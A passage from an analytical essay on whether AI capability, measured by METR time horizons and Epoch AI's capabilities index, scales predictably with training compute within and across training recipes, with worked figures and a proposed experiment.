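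These models have different training recipes, and the relationship between compute and time horizon is much more orderly within one recipe. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) plotted horizon against training compute for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, inferring most of the horizons from benchmark scores. After they adjusted for how well each model had split its compute between parameters and data, a power law with the same exponent for both families, 0.45, explained 95% of the variation within families over about four orders of magnitude. At that exponent, ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

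The LLaMA figures from Ho and colleagues imply exponents between 0.44 and 0.74, depending on the model generation. So training recipes seem to differ in slope as well as level, though each estimate comes from only four models.

The adjustment by Whitfill and colleagues matters because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text. The versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters score 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0 on Epoch AI's current index. Between 8 and 70 billion parameters, the score rises by about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with only about 5 between 70 and 405 billion. The scores have wide error margins, but one would expect smaller gains when a model grows without more training data.

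Changes in recipe have mattered more than compute in recent years. GPT-4 scores 126 on the same index, and every 2026 Claude model in Epoch AI's September data scores above 152. If most of these models used less than 10^26 FLOP, as McCandlish says, they had at most about five times GPT-4's estimated compute. At the average LLaMA rate, a fivefold increase in compute would account for about 6 of the 26 points. The rate may be higher for newer recipes, but it would have to be about four times as high to account for the whole gain.

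"No stable relationship" is therefore too strong. Compute has a fairly predictable effect within a recipe, and a much less predictable one across recipes.

### Why trends over time can't settle the question

Charts of progress over time are far more common than charts of progress against compute. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The size of this change is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by about 40% in October 2024.

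The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of tasks. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI found no acceleration in an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. That index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where RL works well because a computer can check the answers. Benchmark designers also wrote many new tests of multi-step reasoning around the same time, which could have tilted the ECI toward what reasoning models do best.

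None of these trends includes compute. To get from a trend over time to a relationship with compute, we need to know how fast compute grew and how fast recipes improved. Whitfill and colleagues write the connection as

growth in horizon = exponent × (growth in compute + growth in efficiency)

with all growth measured in logarithms. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months, as it did in METR's original data, and training compute grows fourfold a year. Several exponents then fit equally well, as long as efficiency makes up the difference:

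| Exponent | Horizon after 10× compute | Efficiency gain per year | Yearly growth in horizon if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.8× | 3.5× | 1.8× |
| 0.62 | 4.2× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| 0.74 | 5.5× | 1.2× | 1.2× |

All three rows give the same line on METR's chart. The last column may be too optimistic in every row, because laboratories also use compute for experiments that improve their recipes. In Whitfill and colleagues' preferred model, efficiency growth depends entirely on such experiments, so halving the growth of compute would eventually halve the growth of the horizon.

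When progress accelerated in 2024, the yearly gain in ECI scores rose by 7 points. At 9 points per tenfold rise in compute, compute alone could explain that only if its growth had jumped from fourfold to more than twentyfold a year. Industry charts show no such jump in training compute. Something else must have changed, and Epoch AI lists three candidates that arrived together: more RL, more inference compute and models that write out their reasoning. This supports the view that the recipe matters, but it doesn't show that compute stopped mattering, since two of the three use a lot of compute.

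### The next tenfold rise in compute

If a laboratory trains a model with the same recipe but ten times the compute, then on Ord's account the loss falls by about 11% under the 2020 law and the ECI score rises by perhaps 7 to 11 points. That rise in score is no larger than the one from the previous tenfold increase in compute, but it costs ten times as much. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, it equals six to nine months of progress at the frontier.

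Someone who expects small gains in prediction to produce large practical ones can accept all those numbers. They would add that the horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, grows three to five times, from 12 hours to between 34 and 66, and they would expect some uses to go from worthless to profitable. They disagree with Ord's pessimistic reading about whether the new model is worth more than ten times as much as the old one, which neither the loss nor the ECI measures.

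On the sceptical view, these numbers hold for one training recipe at best. Two laboratories that each increase their compute tenfold could get very different gains, and a third could beat them by improving its data or RL without using more compute. Even a laboratory that keeps its recipe fixed could gain less than expected if it runs short of new text, as the largest Llama 3.1 model suggests.

Researchers could test the sceptical view by training models with two modern recipes, both including RL, at three or four compute budgets each, and testing them all on the same tasks, chosen in advance. If ability rises with compute at the same rate under both recipes, compute has a stable effect and the recipe only sets the starting level. If the rates differ, the gain from the next tenfold increase in compute depends on the recipe.
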